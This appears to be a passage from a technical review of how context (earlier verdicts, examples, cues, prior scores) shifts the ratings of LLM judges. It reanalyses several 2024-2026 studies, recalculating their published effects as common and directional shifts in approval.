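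This model requires that all the ratings reflect one dimension of quality, that the random variation has a particular bell-like shape and the same spread in every condition, and that a context moves the position by the same distance at every cut-point. These assumptions can fail, for example if a strong essay makes a judge automatically accept the next answer in 5% of runs and a weak one makes it automatically reject the next answer in 5%. From a baseline of 90%, acceptance would rise to 90.5% after the strong essay and fall to 85.5% after the weak one. These shifts are +0.06 and −0.42 in logits, so the downward shift is still larger even though the two contexts take effect equally often.

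An overall acceptance rate of 90% is also ambiguous. The judge might accept each answer in 90% of runs, or it might always accept 90% of answers and always reject the rest. A one-logit shift would change many verdicts in the first case and almost none in the second. Researchers therefore need to fit the model to individual items, not to the overall acceptance rate.

The model also cannot be used to distinguish a changed opinion from a changed use of the scale, because its formula contains only the difference between m and each cut-point. Moving the target down by one logit therefore gives exactly the same ratings as moving every cut-point up by one. If a context moved the cut-points by different amounts, the change would be detectable in the pattern of ratings. Otherwise, distinguishing the two explanations requires the judge to give a different kind of answer.

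### Moral dilemmas near the ceiling

In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) gave 22 language models moral dilemmas with two possible actions, one of which broke a moral rule. In one dilemma, the only way to save a gang's hostages is to kill its leader. The added context spelled out the benefits of breaking the rule, described the victims' suffering vividly, or replaced strangers with people close to the decision-maker, such as family. Most of the average shifts raised the probability of choosing the rule-breaking action by 5 to 15 percentage points.

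Sauter and Schirmer also gave 20 of the dilemmas to 132 people. Without added context, people chose the rule-breaking action 57% of the time. Stating the benefits raised this by 8.3 percentage points, describing the suffering by 10.5, and making the relationship closer by 12.2. A logistic model that allowed for differences between people and between dilemmas estimated these effects at 0.44, 0.55 and 0.68 logits.

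On average, people were well away from the ceiling, but on some dilemmas they were close to it. Where the right action seemed obvious or routine, nearly everyone made the same choice and context barely changed it. Many models started out more cautious on these dilemmas and shifted a lot with context. Sauter and Schirmer call the human pattern "judgment saturation" and conclude that models often fail to recognise which details matter morally.

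How much room people and models have left on the scale could explain at least part of this difference. A shift of one logit moves a person from 95% to 98% and a model from 50% to 73%, even if both are equally sensitive to the context. The observation comes from a qualitative reading of the dilemmas, which does not separate this explanation from a difference in sensitivity. Logits would be of limited help here, because only about 33 people saw each version of a dilemma, and the logit is infinite if they all choose the same action. Comparing people and models on dilemmas where both start near 50% would be more informative.

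A floor effect may also contribute to the models' results. In 19 of the 22 models, the median probability of choosing the rule-breaking action was below 50%, and many dilemmas were below 25%. Sauter and Schirmer found that almost all the large shifts were upward, but a probability of 10% cannot fall by more than 10 points. If a context pushed half of the dilemmas at 10% up by one logit and the other half down by one, the average probability would still rise by 3.6 points. Most of the rises they found were larger than this, so the floor is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

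They also concluded that a model's sensitivity to context does not depend on its average score without context. When they plotted each model's average with context against its average without, the slope was close to 1, as it would be if context added the same number of points to every model. But a constant shift in logits would give almost the same slope. The averages for different developers' models ran from 29% to 47%, and a shift of 0.4 logits raises 29% by about 9 points and 47% by about 10. The slope estimates were also imprecise. For stated benefits, the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.86 to 1.28.

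### Four ways to test an AI judge

The most direct method to borrow from the human research is to ask for answers in objective units. An experimenter could show the judge a strong or a weak essay, then ask for both a score and the number of factual errors in the target. If the strong essay lowers the score but does not change the count, the judge has probably changed its use of the scale, although its opinion of something other than accuracy could also have changed. Context has already been shown to shift language models' answers in objective units. GPT-5.4's results in finding errors shifted when the prompt stated how many there were, and anchors moved models' estimates on subjects from fjords to percentages. But those contexts were numbers in the same units as the answer, and the studies did not compare a rating with a count after the same strong or weak example.

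Pairwise judging is a form of forced choice, so a context that changes only what the numbers mean should not change the judge's choices. Yet context does change them. Zhou, Huang and colleagues reversed many correct verdicts by adding a cue in favour of the worse answer. Context also changed the choices of Sauter and Schirmer's models, which chose between two fixed actions. The order of the options was reversed in half of the runs so that a preference for the first option could not produce the result. Neither study used a rating scale, so a changed use of the scale cannot explain either effect. In both studies, though, the added text concerned only one of the options. An earlier essay by another student might make both options look worse by the same amount, and the judge would then make the same choice even though its opinion of each had changed.

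Token probabilities show how likely each possible answer was, including those the model didn't give. A judge that always prints the top score, "5", may have become less certain of it, and the probabilities reveal this. Valencia-Clavijo used them to calculate expected answers under high and low anchors. Sauter and Schirmer used them to measure how far context moved Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct between answers labelled A and B. They also recorded how context changed the model's internal activity and averaged these changes. Subtracting the average while the model answered new dilemmas could cancel the effect of the context, and adding it made the effect larger.

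They derived this adjustment from single-letter answers, but it also worked when they averaged over three question formats, one of which had the model write out its chosen action. That suggests the context affected more than the probability of a particular letter, at least in this one small model. Token probabilities alone cannot show whether a judge changed its opinion or its use of the scale, since either could lower the probability of "5". They are also less informative when a judge writes out its reasoning first, because the reasoning may already have determined the score.

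Fixed descriptions for every level are meant to keep scores from drifting. Li and colleagues used prompts that described what each score from 1 to 5 required, then changed only how the scale looked. On a set of 2,780 answers, listing the levels from 5 down to 1 changed 23.6% of GPT-4o's scores and 46.2% of those from the much smaller Qwen3-8B. Replacing the numbers with Roman numerals changed 16.5% and 33.0%. The answers and descriptions stayed the same and the settings kept random variation low, so these shifts probably come mostly from how the models used the scale. Letter grades changed 18.2% and 30.5%, but a C has a conventional meaning that a 3 may not have.

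So a rubric does not completely fix the meaning of a score. It may still help, but Li and colleagues included a description of each score level in every prompt, so their results cannot show how much larger the shifts would have been without one. An experimenter could test this by having the same judge score the same targets after strong and weak essays, with and without the descriptions.

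## Earlier verdicts in the same conversation

Temkit tested whether a judge's earlier verdicts in a conversation affect its later ones, using 84,088 calls to 12 models, from GPT-4.1 Nano and Llama 3.2 3B to GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. When put on a single scale, its figures show judges approving more after every kind of history, and slightly more after rejections than after approvals. The paper instead concludes that judges drift toward whichever verdict has prevailed so far, and also toward "no", but the score behind this conclusion counts "yes" in some conditions and "no" in others.

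### How the study scored bias

The models answered yes-or-no questions about 63 items, judging whether code was ready for production, a comment was appropriate, or a meal was a healthy choice. "Yes" always meant approval. Each model judged each item alone and after a prepared history of 5, 10, 20 or 50 other items with their verdicts, which were 90% "no", 90% "yes" or evenly split. Each combination ran ten times.

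Temkit then calculated a bias score:

bias score = share of replies giving the counted answer after the history − share giving it with no history

The score counts "yes" answers after a mostly "yes" history and "no" answers after a mostly "no" history, so a positive score should mean that the judge shifted toward the more common verdict in the history. When the history is balanced and neither verdict is more common, the score counts "no" answers.

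The mean scores were −0.113 after no-heavy histories, −0.101 after balanced ones and +0.053 after yes-heavy ones. Temkit concludes that any history makes judges more inclined to say "no", and that negative histories have more influence than positive ones. The summary published with the data calls the result "Assimilation, not contrast". But by the score's definition, −0.113 means "no" became less common after no-heavy histories.

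### The same results as approval rates

The following recalculation is this report's, not Temkit's. Every reply in the analysis is either "yes" or "no", so a fall of 11.3 percentage points in "no" is a rise of 11.3 points in "yes". Reversing the sign for scores that count "no" replies puts all three results on the same scale.

| History | Answer counted | Published score | Approval compared with no history | Approval compared with balanced history |
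|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% "no" | "no" | −0.113 | +11.3 points | +1.2 points |
| Evenly split | "no" | −0.101 | +10.1 points | 0 |
| 90% "yes" | "yes" | +0.053 | +5.3 points | −4.8 points |

The yes-heavy history is the high context and the no-heavy history is the low context. Compared with no history, H is +5.3 points and L is +11.3, so the common shift C is +8.3 and the directional shift S is −3.0. Both histories inflated approval, and the difference between them is a slight contrast. Compared with the balanced history, H is −4.8, L is +1.2 and C is −1.8, but S is still −3.0, so there is no net assimilation with either baseline.

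This scale also changes how to read the finding that negative histories have more influence. Temkit compared the sizes of the shifts item by item and found that no-heavy histories had 1.52 times the effect of yes-heavy ones. But that ratio ignores the sign of the shifts, and on average both were upward. A general inflation of 8.3 points combined with a contrast of 3.0 is enough to make L about twice as large as H, even if the judge is not especially sensitive to negative histories.

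Averaging the score over all three histories makes inflation even harder to see. If a judge's approval rate rises by 12 points after every history, its scores are −0.12, −0.12 and +0.12, which average −0.04. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 had averages of −0.038 and −0.041, which could equally come from a 12-point inflation, but Temkit takes these small numbers as a sign that larger models are less affected. A judge that follows its history would get a positive score, yet Temkit calls Qwen3 4B contrarian because its average was positive (+0.025) when most were negative.

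### Checks within the study

The recalculation depends on which answer the score counts, so it is useful to check it against evidence that doesn't use the score. In a separate experiment on code, Temkit recorded the probability that GPT-4.1 Nano's reply would begin with "Yes". The probability was 0.13 with no history, and it rose after both no-heavy and yes-heavy histories, whether they had 5 items or 50. This confirms the inflation for one model on one subject, although a probability that starts at 0.13 has much more room to rise than to fall.

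Approval also rises in the paper's examples, which are the five ambiguous comments on which GPT-4.1 Nano's verdicts changed most after ten mostly negative verdicts. One reads "This is the dumbest idea I've ever heard. Who approved this?" The model rejected all five every time it saw them alone and approved all five every time after the negative history. Temkit's notes to these examples correctly describe this as a shift away from the history. Because these are the most extreme cases, they confirm the direction of the shift but not its usual size.

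Unreadable replies could have distorted the comparison. Temkit's program found no clear "yes" or "no" in 9.7% of replies without a history, compared with 6.3% to 7.4% of replies with one. If the unreadable replies leaned toward approval, the baseline is too low and the inflation is overstated. But DeepSeek V4 Flash gave only 4 unreadable replies in 8,190 calls, and its average score was −0.074, compared with −0.054 for all models, so unreadable replies are unlikely to be the main cause.

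An earlier version of the paper, without DeepSeek V4 Flash, had mean scores of −0.107, −0.097 and +0.049. The same conversion gives rises of 10.7, 9.7 and 4.9 points, so the pattern does not depend on the added model. The released data format has one record per reply, with the history's polarity and the verdict, so researchers can count approvals directly without the bias score. They could also use these counts to calculate a confidence interval for S. The contrast is less secure than the inflation because it is smaller and the paper never tests it on a common scale.

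### Good, ambiguous and bad items

Temkit labelled the items as clearly good, ambiguous or clearly bad, in roughly equal numbers. The table below gives estimates of how approval changed for each group. Most of the figures for ambiguous and bad items come from the coefficients of a statistical model in the paper. The rest come from the published averages, assuming the groups are equal in size.

| Items | After balanced history | After yes-heavy history | After no-heavy history |
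|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly good | +14.1 | +11.7 | +14.5 |
| Ambiguous | +16.1 | +3.9 | +20.7 |
| Clearly bad | +0.1 | +0.3 | −1.3 |
| All | +10.1 | +5.3 | +11.3 |

Approval of clearly good items rose by a similar amount after every history, and approval of clearly bad items hardly changed. Most of the contrast comes from the ambiguous items, for which S is −8.4 points.

These figures also explain a result that Temkit presents as a mixture of assimilation and contrast. In the earlier version of the paper, the mean score was +0.051 when the correct verdict on an item matched the history's prevailing verdict and −0.110 when it didn't. Temkit concludes that judges follow a history that matches the correct verdict and resist one that doesn't.

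The analysis treats "yes" as the correct verdict on both good and ambiguous items. After a yes-heavy history, these items count as matching, and the score rises with "yes" verdicts. After a no-heavy history, they count as mismatched, and the score rises with "no" verdicts. Approval of these items rose in both cases, so the same change produced a positive score in the first case and a negative score in the second. Averaging the relevant table cells gives +0.056 for matching items and −0.116 for mismatched ones. The later version of the paper also has −0.116 for mismatched items.

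A floor on the clearly bad items accounts for only part of this split. If every history raised approval of good and ambiguous items by 12 points and left bad items unchanged, the scores would be +0.08 for matching items and −0.08 for mismatched ones. If approval of bad items also rose by 12 points, the scores would be +0.04 and −0.04. The floor therefore doubles the split in this example, and the rest arises because "yes" is the correct verdict for twice as many items as "no".

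The floor also hides any pull toward "no" on bad items. Approvals could still rise, but a judge that rejects an item with high confidence may need a large push before it approves even once in ten runs. The lack of movement does count against the idea that histories inflated scores simply by making verdicts more erratic, since judges would then have approved some of the bad items too.

### Why uncertain items seem to move more

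Temkit also sorted items by how consistently each model judged them alone. Scores averaged 0.36 standard deviations below zero for the most uncertain items and 0.15 below for those that got the same verdict every time.

But the larger shift doesn't mean that the judge gives the history more weight, because the same change in logits changes the approval rate most near 50%. The paper also reports a correlation of .47 between uncertainty and the absolute size of the shift. Sampling noise produces part of this correlation. If a judge approves an item half the time whatever the context, two sets of ten runs will differ by about 18 percentage points on average, while an item that always gets the same verdict will show no difference.

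Human labels also don't reliably show which items a model is uncertain about. In 79% of the cases involving an item that Temkit had labelled ambiguous, the model gave the same verdict in every baseline run. A team that can run separate conversations for only some items would do better to run the judge several times on each item and choose those where its verdict varies.

### What a history adds besides its verdicts

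Compared with no history, balanced histories raised approval by 10.1 points. No-heavy histories raised it by 1.2 points more than that, and yes-heavy histories by 4.8 points less. Most of the inflation therefore doesn't require an excess of either verdict. It could come from having any earlier conversation or from having judged something before.

To separate the effect of prior conversation from that of prior judging, an experimenter needs histories of the same length without evaluations, such as geography questions and answers. The first version of Temkit's paper mentions this control and leaves it to future work. If approval still rose by about 10 points after such filler, a prior conversation alone would be enough to explain the inflation, but if approval stayed at its baseline, the earlier items or their verdicts would have to be responsible.

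This control also matters for Temkit's finding that histories of 5 and 50 items had about the same effect. Temkit takes this to mean that a judge quickly detects the prevailing verdict, but a judge that reacts to the mere presence of a history would give the same result.

In the other experiment, GPT-4.1 Nano and Llama 3.2 3B judged code after 50 items, of which 45 had balanced verdicts and 5 had mostly negative ones. The negative items came at the start, at the end or spread throughout. The scores were −0.36, −0.39 and −0.38, or rises in approval of 36 to 39 points. Temkit concludes that five biased verdicts are enough to shift the scores wherever they appear. But the comparison has no condition with 50 balanced verdicts, and in the main experiment balanced histories alone produced most of the rise. The negative items may therefore have contributed very little, in which case their position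 would not matter.

The rise may also reflect a greater tendency to say "yes" rather than greater approval. In all three main questions, "yes" meant approval, so a judge that became more inclined to say "yes" would look more lenient. Temkit ran a version with two models that asked "Should this code be rejected?", where "yes" means rejection. The paper reports only the ratio of the shift's size after no-heavy histories to its size after yes-heavy ones. That ratio fell from 1.41 to 1.12 for GPT-4.1 Nano and from 1.11 to 0.98 for Llama 3.2 3B, and neither change was distinguishable from chance. The signed shifts would be more useful, because "yes" should become less common under the reversed question if the histories make the judge more lenient, and more common if they favour the word itself.

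The small contrast also has two possible sources, the verdicts in the histories and the items being judged. The verdicts were accurate, so a no-heavy history contained mostly bad code, unsuitable comments or unhealthy meals. A borderline item may look better after several bad ones, even if the "no" verdicts on them pull the judge toward another "no". Including wrong verdicts in some histories would separate the two effects.

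Temkit recommends starting a new conversation for each item or, where that costs too much, balancing positive and negative items. The recalculation supports the first recommendation for anyone who wants verdicts unaffected by history. Balancing may stop one verdict from dominating, but it would not remove the inflation, because approval was 10 points higher after balanced histories than with no history.

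For a strict judge, though, some inflation could be an improvement. With no history, GPT-4.1 Nano leaned heavily toward "no" on a set of code items, about a third of which were clearly good.

### Better documents first, lower scores later

Search engine researchers had found contrast in AI judges two years earlier. In *AI Can Be Cognitively Biased*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) studied threshold priming, in which the quality of earlier documents changes the standard for later ones. Scholer and colleagues had reported the effect in human assessors in 2013. People who first saw documents of low relevance to a search rated the following documents higher.

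Chen and colleagues used ten search queries, such as "how long is life cycle of flea", and passages that people had already rated from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (a full answer). In each of 20 trials per query, a model scored the same target passages, all with a human rating of 2, after passages rated 3 and, separately, after passages rated 0. It received each batch in one prompt and returned all the scores together.

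The table averages the published results for the ten queries.

| Model | After 4 good passages | After 4 poor passages | S | After 8 good passages | After 8 poor passages | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.37 | 1.86 | −0.25 | 1.30 | 1.86 | −0.28 |
| GPT-4 | 1.08 | 1.67 | −0.29 | 1.29 | 2.06 | −0.38 |
| Llama 2 13B | 1.68 | 2.07 | −0.19 | 1.97 | 2.10 | −0.07 |
| Llama 2 70B | 1.65 | 2.04 | −0.19 | 1.75 | 1.70 | +0.03 |

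All four models showed contrast in the shorter batches, which had four targets. In the longer batches, which had eight, the contrast grew slightly for the GPT models, shrank for Llama 2 13B, and became a very small assimilation for Llama 2 70B (p = .049). In a third set of batches, with four earlier passages and eight targets, Llama 2 70B showed no detectable difference, so adding targets was enough to remove its contrast. Chen and colleagues suggest that the reversal may resemble anchoring, but they did not test this.

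The models never scored the targets without the good or poor passages, so these results establish S but not H, L or C. The human rating of 2 cannot replace that missing baseline. GPT-4 averaged 1.08 and 1.67 in the shorter batches, but these scores may be below 2 only because GPT-4 is a stricter judge than the people who rated the passages.

A follow-up, *Mitigating the Threshold Priming Effect in Large Language Model-Based Relevance Judgments* (2025), prompted models to judge as someone with a particular personality would. It used the same kind of batches but measured priming as the absolute difference between the two means. If a personality prompt changed S from −0.2 to +0.1, the measure would fall by half, from 0.2 to 0.1, even though contrast had become assimilation.

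### Judges that build their own history

Temkit's main experiment used prepared verdicts, but in ordinary use a judge's earlier verdicts are its own. In a smaller test, three models judged 21 items in one conversation. When the good items came first and the bad ones last, the rate of "no" rose from 7% near the start to 100% by the fourteenth item. The earlier version of the paper attributes this rise to accumulating bias, but an unbiased judge would also say "no" more often as the items got worse. The later version acknowledges that the two explanations cannot be separated.

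Li and Ding (2026), in *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges*, avoided this problem by shuffling the items. Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 each accepted or rejected the same 30 research proposals in 200 random orders, with all 30 in one prompt. Gemini accepted 73.0% of proposals that came right after a rejection and 66.6% that came right after an acceptance, a gap of 6.4 points (95% interval 3.9 to 8.9).

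Some of that gap could arise without any influence between verdicts. Each order contains every proposal once, so after a good one has appeared, the remaining proposals are slightly worse on average. With 30 proposals, this can create a gap of up to 3.4 points. Li and Ding account for it with a model that estimates each proposal's quality separately:

log-odds of acceptance = quality + β (if the judge accepted the previous proposal) + γ (if this is the first proposal) + leniency in this batch

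For all three judges, β was negative, so accepting one proposal made them less likely to accept the next. For GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, Li and Ding extended the model to include the previous three verdicts. In 100 new batches, 34 of 36 observed rates of moving between acceptance and rejection fell within the models' 95% prediction intervals.

The first proposal has no earlier verdict, so it is a rough baseline. For Gemini, β was −0.529 and γ was −0.528. For Claude, β was −1.055 and γ was +1.879. Subtracting γ gives the shift in the verdict on the second proposal, compared with judging the same proposal first. The results are in logits, and the conversion to H, L, C and S is again this report's own.

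| Judge | H, after an acceptance | L, after a rejection | C | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.00 | +0.53 | +0.26 | −0.26 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −2.93 | −1.88 | −2.41 | −0.53 |

Claude and Gemini both show contrast, but an earlier verdict sharply deflates Claude's acceptance rate and slightly inflates Gemini's. In Li and Ding's simulation of equally good proposals, Claude accepts 91% of those it judges first and 42% of those it judges second, while Gemini accepts 66% and 70%.

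The common shift is less certain than the contrast, because Gemini's first-position effect was not clearly distinguishable from zero and even the first proposal shared its prompt with 29 others. Scoring each proposal in a separate prompt would show whether the first position is neutral or Claude is unusually lenient there.

*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* found that a small judge, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, gave inflated verdicts when it assessed several criteria in one call. Correct and mistaken approvals both became more common, and the inflation also depended on a criterion's place in the list. The larger GPT-OSS-20B changed much less, so a team that batches its judgments to save money needs to measure the shift for its own judge.

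## Contexts that move scores in one direction only

Temkit's judges approved more after every kind of history. Three other studies from 2026 report a different one-sided result, in which scores shift in only one direction. Ahmad and colleagues found inflation without deflation. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Unfair Judge*, found substantial deflation and little inflation. Kapetanovic and colleagues found deflation in most of their judges but rarely gave them a context that could have raised scores.

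Context may be able to shift a judge's scores in both directions even if a test shows shifts in only one. The scores may have started too close to one end of the scale, or the unfavourable context may have been much further from the target than the favourable one. A team that wrongly concludes that context can only inflate its judge's scores will miss cases where context deflates them.

### Mostly-yes examples

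Ahmad and colleagues tested a judge that checks answers to questions about short videos. LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B answered the questions, and the judge, Llama-3.1-8B, compared each answer with a reference answer and output "Yes" or "No". The judge's prompt also contained four worked examples with verdicts. One set of examples had three "yes" verdicts, one had three "no" verdicts, and two were balanced. The judge graded the same 200 answers with every set, for each of two question collections, NExT-QA and MSVD-QA.

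| Verdicts in the examples | NExT-QA: accepted | Wrongly accepted / rejected | MSVD-QA: accepted | Wrongly accepted / rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 yes, 3 no | 58.0% | 33 / 30 | 64.0% | 31 / 30 |
| 2 yes, 2 no (first set) | 55.5% | 40 / 42 | 61.5% | 35 / 39 |
| 2 yes, 2 no (second set) | 55.0% | 33 / 36 | 66.0% | 32 / 27 |
| 3 yes, 1 no | 86.0% | 66 / 7 | 83.0% | 52 / 13 |
| Human consensus | 56.5% | | 63.5% | |

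Mostly-yes examples put the judge 29.5 points above the human consensus on NExT-QA and 19.5 points above it on MSVD-QA, while mostly-no examples left it close to the consensus. Measured against the average of the balanced sets, H was +30.8 points and L was +2.8 on NExT-QA, and H was +19.3 and L was +0.3 on MSVD-QA. The mostly-yes examples replaced wrong rejections with wrong acceptances, without increasing the total number of mistakes.

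The scale cannot explain this pattern. A judge that accepts 55% of answers has slightly more room to fall than to rise.

#### Does the judge lean toward yes?

Ahmad and colleagues suggest that the judge already leans toward yes, so mostly-yes examples push it further that way, while mostly-no examples first have to offset the lean. But with balanced examples, the judge stayed within 2.5 points of the human consensus and was below it in three of the four runs. Across those runs it made 140 wrong acceptances and 144 wrong rejections, so there is no sign that it was lenient.

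Whether the judge looks lenient depends on the human standard. The two annotators disagreed about 30 of the NExT-QA answers and 28 of the MSVD-QA answers. Another AI model, Claude Opus 4.7, settled these cases in favor of the more lenient annotator. If it had favored the stricter one, the consensus could have been about 15 points lower, and the judge would have seemed to lean toward yes.

Even a real lean toward "Yes" would not easily explain the result. The judge outputs whichever of "Yes" and "No" is more probable, so mostly-yes examples flip the narrowest rejections and mostly-no examples flip the narrowest acceptances. If the strength of its preference follows a bell curve across answers, a judge that leans toward "Yes" will have more narrow acceptances than narrow rejections. Its scores should therefore be easier to push down than up, just as scores near a ceiling have more room to fall.

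The proposed explanation requires the opposite: many answers that the judge only just rejected. That is possible, and the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" for each answer would show whether it is true, but Ahmad and colleagues did not record them.

#### One set of examples for each skew

The mostly-yes set may also have been unusual in some other way. It was the only one of its kind, and it had two questions about the timing of events and one about causes, while each of the other sets had one about timing and two about causes.

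Ahmad and colleagues argue that this difference cannot matter much, because accuracy varied by only about 9 points between types of question. But that variation was between the questions the judge was assessing, so it does not limit the effect of the questions in the examples.

When the prompt contained just one example, acceptance on the full NExT-QA test set ranged from 53.1% to 71.2%, depending on the example. But all the four-example sets except the mostly-yes one gave results within 4.2 points of each other, so ordinary variation between sets is unlikely to produce a jump of almost 30 points.

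The content of the "yes" examples may matter more than their number. Under its instructions, the judge should accept answers that match the reference only indirectly. A "yes" on a loose match helps the judge determine how loose an acceptable match can be, whereas a "no" on a plainly wrong answer adds little information. Keeping the same four examples and changing only their verdicts would separate this effect from the effect of the balance between "yes" and "no".

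#### The same study with a different baseline

Ahmad and colleagues also ran the full test sets without any examples, which provides a second baseline.

| Examples in the prompt | NExT-QA: accepted | MSVD-QA: accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.1% | 77.7% |
| One "yes" (average of two sets) | 61.0% | 78.4% |
| One "no" (average of two sets) | 55.9% | 71.0% |
| Four, mostly "no" | 57.4% | 66.4% |
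| Four, balanced (average of two sets) | 54.4% | 67.4% |
| Four, mostly "yes" | 82.2% | 82.7% |

On MSVD-QA, examples with mostly "no" verdicts lowered acceptance by 11.3 points compared with giving the judge no examples, while examples with mostly "yes" verdicts raised it by 5.0, so deflation was the larger effect by this measure. But balanced examples also lowered acceptance, by 10.3 points, so the "no" verdicts cannot account for most of the fall.

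The judge may not have caused the fall either, because in these runs the model that answered the questions also saw the examples. According to Ahmad and colleagues, the examples led that model to write longer answers, which suited the longer reference answers in NExT-QA but not the mostly one-word answers in MSVD-QA.

The runs with a single example show how such a side effect can make a result look one-sided. On NExT-QA, H was +5.9 points and L was +0.8, which looks like inflation only. On MSVD-QA, H was +0.7 and L was −6.8, which looks like deflation only. The judge followed its examples to a similar degree on both datasets, with a directional shift S of 2.5 points on NExT-QA and 3.7 on MSVD-QA, but the common shift C was +3.3 on NExT-QA and −3.0 on MSVD-QA. These numbers are rough because there were only two sets for each verdict.

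### Favourable and unfavourable cues

Xu and colleagues studied cues that are supposed to be irrelevant to an answer's quality, such as a note about who wrote it. They collected 4,500 answers to questions from nine benchmarks and made a favourable and an unfavourable version of each answer for seven kinds of cue. Seven judges scored the answers from 1 to 10.

| Judge | Baseline | Change with favourable cues | Change with unfavourable cues |
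|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.71 | +0.243 | −0.853 |
| Qwen3-14B | 5.53 | +0.175 | −0.935 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 5.61 | +0.152 | −0.870 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 5.48 | +0.098 | −0.685 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 5.39 | +0.082 | −0.610 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 5.42 | +0.065 | −0.545 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5.27 | +0.020 | −0.360 |

For every judge, unfavourable cues had at least three times the effect of favourable ones. Xu and colleagues compare this to negativity bias, the human tendency to give bad information more weight than good. They describe the judges as starting near a default score and lowering it for unfavourable cues far more readily than they raise it for favourable ones.

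#### Room to rise

The baselines are close to the middle of the scale because the prompt told the judges to be very strict and to give 7 or more only to truly exceptional answers. That instruction may also limit how far scores can rise, even though the maximum of 10 seems too far away to do so. A favourable note could lift an ordinary answer from 5 to 6, but the judge would have to consider the answer exceptional to go higher.

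Xu and colleagues also tested GPT-4.1 without the strict instruction. Its baseline rose to 8.46, favourable cues changed the score by −0.01, and unfavourable ones lowered it by 0.75. The imbalance therefore appears under both prompts, but the baseline is near the top of the scale without the strict instruction and below a ceiling set by the instruction when it is included. A better test would use a prompt that only describes each score level, with answers worth about 5.

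Lack of room for scores to rise cannot be the full explanation, because one favourable cue, a note that the answer had been carefully revised, still raised Llama-3.1-8B's mean score from 5.84 to 6.61 under the strict prompt.

#### Were the paired cues equally strong?

The next table shows each cue's effect on Llama-3.1-8B, with Xu and colleagues' example wording. These figures use the full data, where the baseline was 5.84.

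| Cue | Favourable version | Unfavourable version | H | L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revision | Carefully revised | Raw AI output that no human has reviewed | +0.77 | −0.57 |
| Tone | Neutral, scholarly wording | Emotional, scornful wording | +0.17 | −0.07 |
| Length | A few extra linking phrases | Shorter sentences | +0.16 | −0.60 |
| Citations | An academic reference | "Citation needed" tags and a note that no source supports the claims | +0.02 | −0.79 |
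| Source | GPT-4 | GPT-2 | +0.01 | −0.38 |
| Author | An LGBTQ+ advocate | A known extremist | −0.19 | −0.94 |
| Peer opinion | 96% of reviewers rated it high-quality | 19% of reviewers rated it high-quality | −0.46 | −1.56 |

In several of these pairs, the negative context is stronger than the positive one. Calling the author an extremist is a serious accusation, while calling the author an LGBTQ+ advocate is hardly praise for an answer about moss and trees. Adding one reference is a mild recommendation, but a note that no source supports the claims is a direct criticism.

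The source labels are also unequal, though less obviously. The answers came from models such as GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3, so the label "GPT-4" suggests roughly the quality that the judge could already see. The label "GPT-2" suggests far lower quality, because that model dates from 2019 and could barely hold a conversation.

The two revision notes are better matched, and the favourable one had the larger effect. If this judge had a general negativity bias, the unfavourable note should have had the larger effect here as well.

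Peer opinion is the hardest case to explain by mismatched wording. Notes reporting 96% and 19% approval both lowered the score, even though 96% is further from an even split. The judge may treat any note about earlier ratings as an attempt to influence it, which would lower the score whatever rating the note reported. One test would be to tell the judge that reviewers had rated the answer but leave out the result.

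Xu and colleagues checked whether the cues gave people a reason to change their ratings. Human raters compared original and altered answers and considered them equally good for all six cues tested, which did not include the source labels. This supports calling the judges' shifts a bias. It doesn't show that the favourable and unfavourable versions were equally strong, because two versions that people ignore can still affect a model by different amounts.

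#### How the favourable average was formed

The favourable average in the main table covers only the five of seven cues that inflated scores. Xu and colleagues explain in an appendix that it excludes peer opinion and author identity because those cues lowered scores. The unfavourable average has no such exclusion.

For Llama-3.1-8B, all seven favourable cues average +0.07 on the full data, compared with +0.243 in the main table, which leaves out two of them. The two figures use slightly different sets of questions, but that explains little of the gap, because the five cues in the table average +0.23 on the full data. Leaving out the two cues therefore makes the judges look more prone to inflation than they were, so it did not create the imbalance between inflation and deflation.

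This judge raised its scores by 0.77 for one favourable cue and lowered them by 0.46 for another, so its small average inflation of +0.07 does not show that it ignores favourable cues. Its S is positive for all seven cues, from 0.12 for tone to 0.67 for revision. The common shift varies much more, from +0.10 for revision to −1.01 for peer opinion.

#### Directions inside the model

Xu and colleagues, like Sauter and Schirmer, measured how context changed a model's internal activity, then added or subtracted that change. They extracted a direction for each cue from pairs of original and altered answers whose scores differed by at least two points in the expected direction.

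In Llama-3.1-8B, adding the direction for unfavourable peer opinion while the model read unaltered answers shifted their scores by 3.4 points, compared with 0.3 for a random direction of the same size. When the model read answers with the unfavourable note, subtracting that direction closed about half of the gap to their original scores, even for answers not used to find the direction. Adding the direction for the favourable revision note raised scores by 0.85 points.

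So nothing in the model prevents scores from rising above the baseline. These experiments don't show how often ordinary prompts push the model toward higher or lower scores, because Xu and colleagues selected cases with large shifts and chose the strength of the push.

### Earlier scores that were always low

Kapetanovic and colleagues used 20 fixed answers to tasks in summarization, code review, creative writing and factual questions. GPT-5.2 wrote the answers after being asked to produce competent but not exceptional work. Eight other models scored them from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. One prompt contained no information about earlier attempts, another presented the answer as a revision, and a third also gave an attempt number and an earlier score, chosen at random from 0 to just under 4. The 192,000 calls produced 185,271 usable scores.

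The table compares the prompt with an earlier score to the prompt without any information about earlier attempts.

| Judge | Change in score | 95% interval | Change in pass rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-4.5-Sonnet | −0.706 | −1.139 to −0.245 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.411 | −0.457 to −0.361 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.269 | −0.326 to −0.221 | −4.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.254 | −0.298 to −0.208 | −3.1 |
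| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.233 | −0.324 to −0.150 | −8.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.072 | −0.130 to −0.001 | −5.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.025 | −0.050 to −0.001 | +0.1 |
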